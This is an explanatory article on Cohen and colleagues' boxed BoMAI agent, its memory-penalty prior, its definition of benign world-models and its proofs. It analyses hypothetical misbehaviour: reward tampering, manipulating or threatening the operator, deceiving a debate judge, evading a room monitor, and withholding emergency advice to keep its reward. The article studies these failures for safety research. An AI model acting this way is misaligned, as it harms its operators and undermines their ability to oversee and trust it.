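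The assumption requires a test for whether two procedures are different. The paper treats them as similar if the same short English sentence, without any "if this, do that" instructions, approximately describes both. For example, a function that gives the population of a city is similar to one that gives the population of a planet, because "how many people live there" describes both. According to a footnote, ordinary definitions of these vague terms are enough, as long as they stay the same throughout the proof.

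A commenter asked whether any universal machine could satisfy such a condition. Cohen replied that one could build the machine to translate each program into English first, since every computable function has an English description, even if a laborious one. This answers the commenter's question but fits poorly with the rest of the design, because a penalty on states and steps is an exact quantity, and the assumption requires it to agree with what an English speaker would find simple.

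### One episode of the 2020 design

In a February 2020 note on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen called the new prior "totally different, and much better". It penalises the memory that a model uses during an episode. The antechamber had been removed, and the Useless Computation and No Grue assumptions had become obsolete.

In the 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues, a world-model is again a Turing machine. It reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. It also has two working tapes. One has exactly $\ell$ cells, and the other has no limit. The machine works in two phases, one between episodes and one during them. For a given-reward model, episode 12 might go as follows:

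1. Before the episode, the machine can use both working tapes for as long as it likes, but it produces no output. It simulates the operator's evening at home, the bad news at breakfast and the journey to the laboratory. It then sets up the room, with the operator in it, on the bounded tape.
2. The machine reads the first action of the episode. From this point on, it cannot use the unbounded tape.
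3. On the $\ell$ cells of the bounded tape, it works out how the operator responds, and it writes down the observation and the reward. It reads the next action and does the same again until the episode is over.
4. The unbounded tape becomes available again. The machine transfers what the operator now knows to its simulation of the outside world, and works out what he does with it before episode 13.

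Outside events during the episode take up little space on the bounded tape. If a lorry will pass the building at noon and startle the operator, the machine can work this out beforehand and store only the noise and the time, because nothing the agent does during the episode affects the lorry. The sealed room therefore also lets an accurate model finish its computations about the outside world before the first action arrives.

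The stored-reward model cannot prepare its rewards in the same way, because they depend on what happens outside after the episode, which depends on actions that the machine hasn't yet read. Once it has read them, it can no longer use the unbounded tape, so it has to simulate the aftermath on the bounded one. It might instead prepare a table with an outcome for every possible sequence of actions, but it would have to copy this table to the bounded tape before the episode began. With only two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences, and each would take up at least one cell. A shorter summary might be enough, so it remains an assumption, called the Space Requirements Assumption, that accurate models of this kind need more cells.

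The measure ignores running time, so a machine with a small tape may take any number of steps. This removes a difficulty that a forum reader had raised about the 2019 prior. The world obeys quantum mechanics, and the best known methods for simulating quantum systems in general on an ordinary computer take exponentially many steps. Under that prior, an accurate model of physics could therefore start with so little weight that the agent would never see enough data to adopt it. Cohen answered that the theorems would still hold, which is true but does not reduce the amount of data the agent would need. A memory penalty penalises such models less, because an ordinary computer with enough time can simulate a quantum one using only a polynomial amount of memory, a standard result in complexity theory.

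### Two models and a choice of β

Each model's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, so each additional memory cell multiplies it by $\beta$. The weight also depends on the model's program, as it did in 2019. The penalty on memory therefore has to outweigh any advantage a dangerous model gets from its program.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a given-reward model and a stored-reward model fit all the data equally well. The stored-reward model needs 2 more memory cells, but its program is 5 bits shorter. Suppose also that each bit of program halves the weight, as in Solomonoff's prior. The ratio of the stored-reward model's weight to the given-reward model's is then

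$$2^5 \times \beta^2$$

| β | Factor for 5 fewer bits | Factor for 2 more cells | Stored-reward to given-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 1/4 | 8 to 1 |
| 1/16 | 32 | 1/256 | 1 to 8 |

At $\beta = 1/2$, each memory cell is penalised as much as one bit of program. The stored-reward model's extra memory adds 2 bits to its penalty, but its shorter program saves 5, so it is favoured by 8 to 1. At $\beta = 1/16$, each cell counts as 4 bits, which raises the memory penalty to 8 bits and favours the given-reward model by 8 to 1. The two models have equal weight when $\beta$ is about 0.18. If they were the most probable models, the agent would plan with the stored-reward model at $\beta = 1/2$ and the given-reward model at $\beta = 1/16$.

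When the proposal still penalised computing time instead of memory, Cohen wrote on the forum that the penalty has to matter more than simplicity, but not more than accuracy. Data will rule out inaccurate models, but the designer can use only $\beta$ against a model that is as accurate as the true one and has a shorter program. A single value of $\beta$ has to work against every such model, and a smaller value delays learning because the true model is also penalised for its memory.

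If the stored-reward model needed 2 fewer cells instead of 2 more, the odds would favour it by 128 to 1 at $\beta = 1/2$, and a stricter penalty of $\beta = 1/16$ would raise them to 8,192 to 1.

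## What makes a world-model benign, and what a benign model still permits

Proving that the memory penalty works requires an exact test for the world-models it should favour. Cohen and colleagues call a model that passes their test benign. Roughly, a benign model does not treat an episode's rewards as effects of outside events caused by actions in that episode.

Cohen and colleagues point out that this rough version contains a type error. A world-model is a program that prints numbers, and events in the outside world do not cause those numbers, just as tomorrow's rain does not cause today's forecast. The reward that the stored-reward model prints for a step is therefore not an effect of tampering, even if the program computed it by simulating tampering. Looking inside the program may not help, because a model need not contain anything that people would recognise as a representation of the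 world, as they note in the 2021 version.

They solve this by finding a real-world quantity that behaves exactly as the model's reward does, and then looking at the causes of that quantity.

### From a real-world feature to a benign model

The 2020 paper does this in four steps, Definitions 2 to 5. A real-world feature $F$ is a partial function from the state of the world to the numbers between 0 and 1. "Partial" means that $F$ may have no value in some states. For example, the fullness of the operator's cup has a value only while he has a cup. The paper does not specify what a state of the world is.

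A feature is properly timed if it has a value at least once between any two consecutive actions, whatever the agent does. The model prints a reward after every action, so the feature needs a value to compare with each reward. The number the operator has entered since the last action is properly timed, but the cup is not, because he may not have a cup. For a feature $F$, $F_{(i,j)}$ stands for the first value that $F$ takes after action $j$ of episode $i$.

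A world-model $\nu$ models a properly timed feature $F$ if, for every sequence of actions $\alpha$, every step and every number $x$,

$$P_{\text{world}}\big(F_{(i,j)} = x \,;\, \alpha\big) = P_{\nu}\big(r_{(i,j)} = x \,;\, \alpha\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the feature has the value $x$ in the real world when the agent takes the actions in $\alpha$ up to that step. The right side is the probability that the model prints the reward $x$ when it reads the same actions. The match must hold for all action sequences, including those the agent will never try. Without this requirement, the given-reward and stored-reward models would match the same features, because they differ only when someone tries to tamper.

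Finally, a model is benign if it models a feature whose value in episode $i$ is not causally downstream of any outside-world feature that is itself causally downstream of the actions of episode $i$. This test depends only on real causes, regardless of what causal structure the program's code appears to describe.

### Six models under the definition

| How the model sets the reward | Natural feature it matches | Benign? |
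|---|---|---|
| Given-reward model | The number the operator enters | Yes |
| Stored-reward model | What the computer's memory later holds | No |
| Reads a thermometer on the laboratory roof | The temperature at each step | Yes |
| Predicts that a certain speech will make the operator enter 1 | The number the operator enters | Yes, if the prediction is right |
| Follows the given-reward model, except that one odd string pays 1 | 1 if the string is on the screen, otherwise the number entered | Yes |
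| Prints rewards by a garbled calculation | None | No |

The stored-reward model is not benign, whether or not a "state" includes the world's future. On the ordinary understanding it doesn't, so what the memory will hold in a year is not yet settled between one action and the next, and isn't a properly timed feature. If a state does include the future, the feature is properly timed but descends from tampering outside the room.

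A benign model can let the outside world determine the reward, as when the reward is the reading of a thermometer on a roof. The agent cannot change the roof's temperature during an episode, so every action has the same expected reward and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Such an agent would be useless but would not seek power. If an operator left at the end of episode 12 and put a heater beside the thermometer, the reward in episode 13 might rise, but the agent in episode 12 doesn't count that reward.

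A persuasive speech affects the operator inside the room, where he also enters the reward. An accurate given-reward model will therefore predict the reward that any successful speech would earn. A benign model can also be false, as the odd string example shows. An agent that plans with that model will print the string, the operator will probably enter a low reward, and the agent will then give the model less weight.

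The garbled model is non-benign because it matches nothing, even though it may give the agent no reason to seek power. The 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues mentions this possibility, so whether a model is benign doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

### Whether contrived features make the test too easy

The odd string also points to a problem with the definition. This criticism is an inference from the wording and does not come from the papers.

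The odd-string model matches a feature that checks the screen for one string and gives that string a special value. The definitions also allow a feature that assigns a value to every possible text in this way. For example, the stored-reward model prints a reward for each text the agent might produce, and a feature could read the agent's text from the computer and take the value that model would print. If the model's rewards are partly random, the feature could also depend on electrical noise in the room.

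This feature is properly timed, and by definition it matches the stored-reward model under every action sequence. Its value depends only on things in the room, so the stored-reward model is benign. The same construction works for any world-model if the world keeps an accurate record of the agent's past actions, so the definition, read literally, excludes nothing in that case. An agent that planned with the stored-reward model would still write the text that tricks the operator into tampering.

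Cohen and his co-authors presumably mean to count only natural features, such as the number the operator enters, because their 2021 remark about models that match nothing recognisable makes sense only on that reading. The 2019 version had a roughly similar limit, since it compared procedures by whether one short English sentence described both. When a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether one could always find another feature arbitrarily close to a given one, Cohen agreed, but answered that there are only finitely many short English sentences. A limit on length might not be enough here, because "what the memory would hold if the operator acted on this text" is short. The definition would have to exclude features that depend on a prediction about the outside world.

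Excluding contrived features makes the test too strict in another respect, because the match has to be exact. Suppose the operator has a 70 per cent chance of entering 0.6 after some action, and a model of the room puts the chance at 69 per cent. The model doesn't exactly match the number he enters, so if it matches no other natural feature, it counts as non-benign, although it gives the agent no more reason to act outside the room than the true model does. The assumption that accurate non-benign models need more memory than the true model would then have to cover slightly simplified models of the room, which might well need less memory. A workable definition would probably allow small errors.

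There is a smaller gap in the claim that maximising reward inside a model is the same as maximising the feature in the world. Suppose the operator tosses a coin, types the result and enters a reward of 1 if the agent's next action repeats it. For any action sequence fixed in advance, the reward is 1 half the time. A second coin that nobody looks at has the same distribution, so it counts as a feature the model matches. But an agent that reads the result before acting can earn 1 every time, even though its actions never affect the second coin. The definition could avoid this by requiring the model to match the joint distribution of the feature and the observations.

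### The objection to the word

The first draft called the agent itself benign. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that this fit neither the everyday meaning nor any earlier technical one, because in the limit the agent would manipulate the operator's mind to maximise its reward if it could. Cohen confirmed that the design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator. By "benign" he meant that the agent has no goals in the outside world, and the intuition behind the word was "not existentially dangerous".

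Dai thought even that was too strong a claim, because manipulation could have powerful effects outside the room even if the agent did not aim for them. The participants considered the terms "aligned", "domesticated" and "unambitious". Cohen chose "unambitious" for the title, and explained in a May 2019 note on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that this was what he had formally shown. He still suspected that the agent would be benign in the ordinary sense, but offered only an informal argument. The papers still use "benign" as the technical term for describing a world-model.

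### Manipulating the operator

BoMAI is free to manipulate the operator, and one commenter concluded that once it has an accurate model, it will do so whenever it expects a reward below 1. It would therefore never solve a problem that is harder than manipulating him.

Whether that is right depends on what "harder" means. Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.7 at each, for a total of 7. Alternatively, the agent can spend three steps winning the operator over, at 0.5 each. With probability $p$ he then enters 1 for each of the remaining seven steps, and otherwise he enters 0. The expected total is

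$$1.5 + 7p$$

Manipulation has a higher expected reward than honest work if $p$ is above about 0.79. If honest work earns only 0.4 per step, the threshold falls to about 0.36. But if honest work would earn 1 at every step, manipulation gains nothing, however difficult the work is. BoMAI is an idealised planner and loses no reward by thinking hard. The commenter's claim therefore overstates the problem for BoMAI itself, though it may hold for a real system that searches for plans and settles on the first good one. A strict operator who rarely gives full marks thus increases the incentive to manipulate him.

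Cohen accepted the commenter's conclusion but expected manipulation to be "pretty hard" compared with other tasks. If it turned out to be easy, he suggested, people could change the setup by adding a monitor to the room, who would watch the operator and could set the episode's rewards to 0 if anything looked suspicious. In a similar design, the monitor could only end the episode. If a monitor reduced $p$ from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected total from manipulation would fall from 7.1 to 4.3, below the 7 from honest work.

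The commenter replied that this would make the system more dangerous. He thought an easily manipulated operator makes the system safer, because the agent never needs to try anything more drastic, while an operator who resists gives it a reason to look for another way out, perhaps through the electrical circuits. Cohen held that the safety comes instead from the agent having no goals outside the room. If the room is secure, the monitor removes one way to get unearned reward without making the outside world any more useful to the agent, but the commenter's worry still applies if the room is not secure.

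### Which tasks the operator can reward

Manipulation is the extreme case of a more ordinary problem, which is that the operator can reward only what he can judge before the episode ends. The agent therefore has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only to the extent that he can tell the difference. Paul Christiano made this objection to the draft, adding that someone who relied on such answers would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

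Some tasks avoid the problem because a machine can score the agent's output. Cohen's example was an automatic laboratory that reads the agent's text as a recipe for a protein, makes the protein, measures how it behaves and sets the reward accordingly. He noted that sealing the room then matters more, because it would contain whatever the agent had designed.

For other tasks, Cohen and colleagues propose using several episodes. If the operators discover that a convincing solution was faulty, they return with a better understanding of the problem and ask for another proposal. In the next episode, they ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. Each round should make them better judges. Cohen expected correct reasoning to become a good way for the agent to seem convincing, because the operators would get better at dismissing bad arguments than good ones.

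Dai replied that the criticism would be just as optimised to sound good as the proposal. Testing the criticism takes another episode, and testing that answer takes one more. If every argument has ten plausible objections, five rounds contain 100,000 lines of argument for people to search by hand. Cohen accepted that the search is exponential but hoped that operators, as they improved, would need to explore only a little of it. Both acknowledged that they couldn't predict how well a human judge would do.

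The 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues offers two variants that aim at correct answers. One adapts the debate method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question and a person decides who wins. Without a sealed room, either debater could gain by seizing power outside and settling the debate in its own favour. The variant seals both debaters in the room with the judge, and both lose if the door opens early.

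Dai had already objected that a debater who is about to lose can warn the judge that the other side's next message will take over his mind. Cohen suggested that the judge could then stop reading and give the accuser a 25 per cent chance of winning. Dai replied that a debater who really was manipulating the judge would still win 75 per cent of the time after being caught. Cohen then suggested making the accuser explain the manipulation while the debate continued. That works only if exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out, and Dai found no argument for this in the debate paper.

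The other variant has no reward. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters his credence $c$, the probability he gives to its happening. People later check what happened, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of this score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \ln c & \text{if the event happens} \\ \ln(1-c) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

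Suppose the events are successes of experimental treatments, and nine in ten treatments fail. An agent could tell the operator to enter 10 per cent every time, which gives an average score of about −0.33. An agent that helped him work out which treatments succeed could bring the average close to 0, the maximum. Cohen had described an earlier version on the forum and warned that a cruder scoring rule would reward advice like this 10 per cent rule, since most things don't work.

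The variant has the agent predict the log of past and future results as a plain sequence, without taking its own actions into account. The agent therefore does not believe that it can change the results, so it does not try to influence the events, even though they happen outside the room. The paper claims only that this design reduces the chance of deception. That caution is sensible, because an operator who typed in whatever number the agent told him would score well without understanding anything.

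### Emergencies and threats

Dai also gave an example in which the operator's safety conflicts with the reward. An operator describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. Even if he does, the agent will say no, because a yes would make him leave and the remaining rewards would be 0. Cohen replied that the agent can do only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving. This concedes the point, since the task here becomes giving an answer that sounds plausible. A single total reward would remove the incentive to detain the operator, but he would still have to recognise a good answer.

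Cohen and colleagues consider threats more serious than wrong answers. BoMAI could demand high rewards and threaten to cause damage in the outside world. It would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens there. The authors give two reasons not to regard this as extremely dangerous:

- BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing outside.
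- A threat of worldwide catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available to it.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. The paper accepts that the operator might carry out the agent's plan unknowingly, so he cannot always tell which actions to avoid. If he did nothing, he would also lose the agent's answers, which were the purpose of the episode. The agent could also claim that an earlier operator had already set the damage in motion. The agent would have had no reason to arrange this, but the operator in the room could not check whether the claim was true.

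### Side effects outside the room, and correction by trial

Manipulating the operator could affect the outside world even if the agent never aims to do so. Dai worried less about hypnosis than about a world view that implied people should be generous to the AI, or a run of answers that felt deeply insightful. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that something like this would be the agent's best strategy if episodes and answers were long enough. The operator might then want to spread these ideas. In the worst case, the ideas could permanently limit what humanity achieves, for example by entrenching bad answers to moral questions.

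In a reply about *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen argued that surprising outcomes usually need something that optimises for them. A superintelligence that set out to spread a ruinous idea would probably succeed, but BoMAI optimises only for high rewards from its operator. He doubted that an idea would happen to be both ruinous and highly contagious, and judged that Christianity, a historical comparison, was neither. He accepted that no one can rule out side effects, because effects outside the room are the only reason to use the system.

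Cohen's broader reply was that people can correct all these failures by trial and error. He argued that an agent without outside ambitions will not cause an irreversible disaster on purpose, so its designers can tinker with the setup as they do with present systems. Dai answered that repeated repairs increase the risk, because each time people block one kind of manipulation and try again, they face another. If each kind had a 2 per cent chance of being catastrophic, working through ten instead of abandoning the design after the first would raise the total risk from 2 per cent to about 18 per cent. Cohen was not persuaded, mainly because he thought the chance for each kind was very small.

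Correction by trial also depends on someone noticing the failure. A false claim about a drug will usually fail in the laboratory, and the researcher will return knowing more. A commenter gave a harder example, in which advice to build wind farms might look good, but the farms could kill birds and so let pests multiply after the episode had ended. People would still eventually see the pests. With manipulation, the person best placed to report the failure is the one whose judgement the agent has changed, and no laboratory test can expose a change in his moral views.

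Operators may also be easier to influence than Cohen expected. In controlled experiments, conversations with AI systems have changed people's stated opinions, in some cases more than human persuaders did.

These results do not confirm Dai's scenario. They show changes in people's stated opinions, but not that a trained assessor would give full marks for worthless work or that persuaded people go on to persuade others. They do count against relying on a single operator to resist persuasion. They also suggest that researchers could improve the trials by measuring persuasion in controlled experiments instead of waiting for an operator to report it. Cohen's reply is therefore convincing for answers that people can test independently. For manipulation, it depends on checks by people who were not in the room and on the first serious failure being mild.

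### Simulated people

The definition of "benign" concerns only the rewards a model outputs, and places no limit on what happens while the model computes them. A forum user, cousin_it, asked how the agent would know to avoid running simulations that contain a lot of suffering. Cohen answered that it would not, and that someone would have to add this feature.

BoMAI needs an accurate world-model, which would simulate the operator in detail. To choose a plan, the agent has to compare how the operator would respond to different actions, some of which would distress him. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated person can suffer. If one can, planning would harm the simulated operator inside the computer, even if the agent never took the cruel actions. Neither the sealed room nor the memory penalty would prevent this.

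### What the owners gain by dropping the restrictions

The limits on what an operator can reward also affect how people would use the system. One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that the proposal divides a larger system in two and declares one part safe. The other part, he said, is the owners, who may take risks to stay ahead of rivals, for example in a race between American and Chinese operators. Cohen asked what could solve such a race besides technical proposals and international treaties, and thought people could work on these one at a time.

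That is a fair division of labour, but the design affects how much an owner gains by breaking its rules. The obvious way to avoid rewarding convincing but wrong answers is to wait for results. Instead of judging a cancer proposal in the room, the owner could test the treatment for a year and then enter the reward. This would probably produce better proposals, but it would also make the reward depend on outside events that the agent's actions had influenced. An accurate world-model would then no longer be benign, and the agent would gain reward by controlling the trial.

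## The proof that a memory penalty eventually selects benign models

Cohen and colleagues prove that a harsh enough memory penalty will probably lead BoMAI to plan with benign models from some episode onwards. The penalty rules out models that need more within-episode memory than the true model, and experience rules out models that predict badly. By assumption, every non-benign model falls into at least one of these groups, so only benign models remain.

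### What the proof assumes

The proof rests on three premises:

1. The true world-model, written $\mu$, is one of the agent's candidates.
2. Accurate non-benign models need more within-episode memory than $\mu$ does. This is the Space Requirements Assumption.
3. Nobody tampers with the computer that runs the agent.

The first premise, Prior Support, holds if some program with access to random bits could reproduce the world's probabilities. The authors consider this a very weak requirement. This premise is also why nobody could run BoMAI, since the agent has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

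The Space Requirements Assumption uses a strict definition of "accurate". A model is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after episode $i$ if, given the history so far and the policy the agent follows, the probability it assigns to every event in the whole future differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$. The largest such difference is the total variation distance. Suppose the true chance that the operator never again enters a reward below 0.2 is 30 per cent. A 0.01-accurate model must assign this a probability between 29 and 31 per cent. A model that predicts each next reward almost correctly can still fail this test, because small errors can add up over endless episodes. The strict definition makes the assumption easier to satisfy, since it has to hold for fewer models. But the test covers only the actions the agent takes, so the stored-reward model can pass it.

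The authors remark that every result in computer science assumes an untampered computer. This assumption matters more here than usual because an agent that plans with the stored-reward model would try to tamper with the computer. If an early attempt succeeded, the theorem would no longer apply to that run.

### A fair bet against the true model

The half of the proof that concerns the penalty uses a lemma about how often a false model can look much better than the true one. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves the lemma in a few lines, and a betting game makes it easy to follow.

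Suppose the true model gives a coin an even chance of heads, and a rival gives it 80 per cent. A gambler who trusts the rival starts with £1 and always spreads all her money over heads and tails in the rival's proportions, at the true model's fair odds. Heads multiplies her money by 1.6 and tails multiplies it by 0.4, so on average she neither gains nor loses. After any history $h$, her money equals the probability the rival gave to $h$ divided by the probability the true model gave to it. Her average stays at £1 however long she plays. She therefore cannot have £100 with a probability above 1 per cent, since that alone would push the average above £1. Hutter's lemma extends this to an endless game. For any true model $P$, any rival $Q$ and any number $c$,

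$$P\left[\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)} \ge c \ \text{ infinitely often}\right] \le \frac{1}{c}$$

Lemma 1 of the 2020 paper applies this to memory. Call a model heavy if it needs more within-episode memory than $\mu$.

1. Merge all the heavy models into one blend, $\rho$, which averages their predictions by prior weight. Give $\rho$ their total prior weight, $W$.
2. If some heavy model is the most probable model, its posterior weight is at least that of $\mu$. The blend includes that model, so the blend's weight is at least that of $\mu$ too.
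3. The blend started with weight $W$ and $\mu$ with weight $w(\mu)$. To catch up, the blend must have predicted the history better by a factor of at least $w(\mu)/W$. By Hutter's lemma, the chance that this happens infinitely often is at most $W/w(\mu)$.
4. Every heavy model pays for at least one more cell than $\mu$, so $W/w(\mu)$ shrinks towards 0 as $\beta$ does.

The blend is necessary because there are infinitely many heavy models. A bound on each one separately would still allow an endless succession of them, each the most probable model just once. With $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the most probable model at the start of episode $i$, the lemma reads

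$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)}) \le \mathrm{Space}(\mu)\right] = 1$$

The infimum means the result holds even for the least favourable policy $\pi$. The proof needs this because $\beta$ affects which model the agent plans with, and therefore how it acts and what data it sees.

The published proof also claims the converse of step 2, that whenever the most probable model isn't heavy, it outweighs the blend. This can fail, since many heavy models with a little weight each may together outweigh that model. The error is harmless because the proof never uses the claim.

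The argument also supports a stronger conclusion than the one in the papers. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games, the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches £$c$ is at most $1/c$. So with probability at least $1 - W/w(\mu)$, BoMAI never plans with a heavy model, even in its first episode. Any delay before BoMAI selects benign models must come from the other half of the proof.

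### From light models to benign ones

That other half is Hutter's main theorem. If the true model is one of countably many candidates, the predictions of the most probable model approach the true probabilities in total variation, with probability 1. The theorem holds even if the data follow no stable pattern and the agent never settles on one model. Hutter describes cases in which the choice alternates forever between two models whose predictions become indistinguishable. For BoMAI, the theorem means that from some episode onwards the most probable model is always $\varepsilon$-accurate about the results of the actions the agent takes.

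Theorem 5, which the authors call Eventual Benignity, combines three facts:

- From some episode onwards, the most probable model is $\varepsilon$-accurate. This has probability 1.
- Every $\varepsilon$-accurate non-benign model is heavy. By the Space Requirements Assumption, this has probability 1.
- From some episode onwards, the most probable model is not heavy. By Lemma 1, the probability of this approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

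Suppose all three hold, and that late in the run BoMAI plans with a non-benign model. That model is accurate, so it is heavy, which contradicts the third fact. Every late model is therefore benign:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ P^{\pi^B}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1$$

Here $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's own policy. The designer first picks an acceptable chance of failure, such as 1 per cent. Some value of $\beta$ is then small enough to meet it, but how small depends on $w(\mu)$, which she doesn't know, and she has to fix $\beta$ before the run starts. With such a $\beta$, there is a probability of at least 99 per cent that the run will contain an episode $i_0$ after which every model the agent plans with is benign. In the remaining cases, non-benign models may keep coming back for ever.

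The episode $i_0$ varies from run to run, and the agent cannot tell from its observations when it has reached it. No formula bounds $i_0$ in terms of prior weights. Hutter explains why using two models of a string of digits. One predicts ones forever, while the true one predicts $n$ ones and then zeros. No data can distinguish them before step $n$, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large. Similarly, two models of BoMAI's room might agree until the laboratory changes its marking rules in episode 1,000,000.

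$\beta$ must stay above 0. If it were 0, a true model that needed more than the smallest possible tape would have no prior weight, and the agent could never learn it.

### How the agent comes to match its mentor

A safe agent could still be useless, so the authors also prove four theorems about competence. These theorems depend on exploration, but not on the room or the memory penalty. An agent that always follows the best plan in its current model may never test the alternatives, as with the untouched lever. Hutter makes the same point about his own theorem and warns that maximising estimated value is often a bad policy for this reason.

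BoMAI explores for whole episodes at a time. At the start of each, it calculates how much it would expect to learn if the human mentor chose the actions. It then hands over control with probability

$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer picks. Information gain measures how far the agent's beliefs would move, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves. Suppose the agent considers two models equally likely and a mentor-led episode would show which is right. The expected gain is 1 bit, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the mentor takes over with probability 0.1. If the agent is already 99 per cent sure of one model, the expected gain is about 0.08 bits and the probability falls to 0.008.

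Theorem 1 shows that the mentor's role fades. The sum of the squared exploration probabilities over all episodes has a finite expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i^2\right] \le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

$\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty, and $w(\pi^h)$ is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, which Prior Support also covers. The mentor leads an episode with probability $p$, and such an episode has an expected gain of at least $p/\eta$. Each episode therefore has an expected gain of at least $p^2/\eta$, and the sum of the expected gains cannot exceed $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. This bound holds under the agent's own expectations, which average over every world it considers possible. The true world and mentor make up only a share $w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)$ of that average, so the actual sum may be larger by a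 factor of up to $1/(w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu))$.

The agent may keep asking the mentor forever even if the sum of squares is finite. If the mentor led episode $i$ with probability $1/i$, the squares of these probabilities would add up to about 1.6, yet the mentor would lead about 14 of the first million episodes, and there would always be more to come. The papers summarise the theorem as a decline faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$. This holds if the probability falls steadily, but the theorem also allows increasingly rare spikes, for instance after a surprising observation.

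According to Theorem 2, the most probable model becomes accurate about what would happen if the mentor took over. The proof in the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues shows why a large error could not last. Let $z$ be the lowest posterior weight that the truth ever has. With probability 1, $z$ is above 0. If the most probable model is wrong by $\varepsilon$ about some possible course of a mentor-led episode, then seeing that course would shift noticeable weight between this model and the true one. The agent therefore expects to learn something, and its exploration probability (unless it is already 1) is at least

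$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\, z^3\, \varepsilon\left(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

By Theorem 1, the exploration probability tends to 0, so errors of that size must stop. But the floor is very low, about 1.3 in 10 billion with $\eta = 1$, $z = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The authors add that the agent cannot work out the factor that links its expected gain to its error, so a mentor cannot conclude that the model is good from rarely being called.

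Theorem 3 establishes the same accuracy for the agent's own plans, and Theorem 4 uses this to limit how far the agent's reward can fall short of the mentor's. Suppose the mentor would earn 6 in the next episode, and the model's estimates for both the mentor and the agent's plan are off by at most 0.1. The model then predicts at least 5.9 for the mentor. The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so the prediction for its plan is also at least 5.9, and the plan actually earns at least 5.8. The possible shortfall shrinks to zero as the errors do.

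The authors call this human-level intelligence and suspect BoMAI would do far better, because people don't learn everything their observations could teach them. They suggest many copies could share one mentor, and people could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, though further improvement would then no longer be guaranteed.

Theorem 4 is weaker than its name suggests, because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the same point in the same history. If the agent had ruined the laboratory's equipment in episode 3, the theorem would still hold, because the mentor would also score badly afterwards.

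### What a small β costs

The papers don't recommend a value of $\beta$. The following arithmetic uses invented figures to show what the proof's bound would demand. Suppose the prior weight of program $k$ with a tape of $\ell$ cells is

$$w(k)\,(1-\beta)\,\beta^{\ell-1}$$

and that the true model's program takes 100 bits, so its $w(k)$ is $2^{-100}$. If the true model needs $L$ cells, all the heavy models together have a weight of $\beta^{L}$. The bound on the chance of failure is then

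$$\frac{W}{w(\mu)} = \frac{\beta^{L}}{2^{-100}(1-\beta)\beta^{L-1}} = \frac{2^{100}\,\beta}{1-\beta}$$

The number of cells cancels out, so the required $\beta$ doesn't depend on how much memory the true model uses, though it does depend heavily on the length of that model's program.

| Length of the true program | Accepted chance of failure | Required β | Evidence needed per extra cell |
|---|---|---|---|
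| 100 bits | 1 in 100 | 7.9 × 10⁻³³ | 107 bits |
| 100 bits | 1 in a million | 7.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 120 bits |
| 1,000 bits | 1 in 100 | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 1,007 bits |

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one model relative to another. In the first row, the evidence for a model with one more cell than a rival must overcome odds of about $10^{32}$ to 1 against it before the agent will prefer it.

The last row matters because $\mu$ can be any perfectly accurate program. A program that represents the room in fewer memory cells makes the Space Requirements Assumption easier to satisfy, since non-benign models then have a lower memory use to exceed. But that program may need extra code, and every bit of code adds a bit to the penalty on every cell.

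Now suppose the true model needs a million more cells than a cruder model with an equally long program, and predicts each episode 0.1 bits better. At 107 bits per cell, the true model starts about 107 million bits behind, and recovering that deficit takes about a billion episodes. If hour-long episodes ran back to back, that would be around 120,000 years. At $\beta = 1/2$, it would take 10 million episodes.

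The bound on exploration also becomes looser, because $w(\mu)$ is in its denominator. Each additional cell that the true model needs multiplies the bound by about $1.3 \times 10^{32}$. If the model needs a million cells, the bound has about 32 million digits. The entropy in the numerator does not offset this, because a tiny $\beta$ leaves almost no uncertainty about the length of the tape.

These figures are sufficient conditions, not forecasts. The bound treats the whole blend of heavy models as if it could be selected, although most of them would predict badly. The agent may also explore far less than the exploration bound allows.

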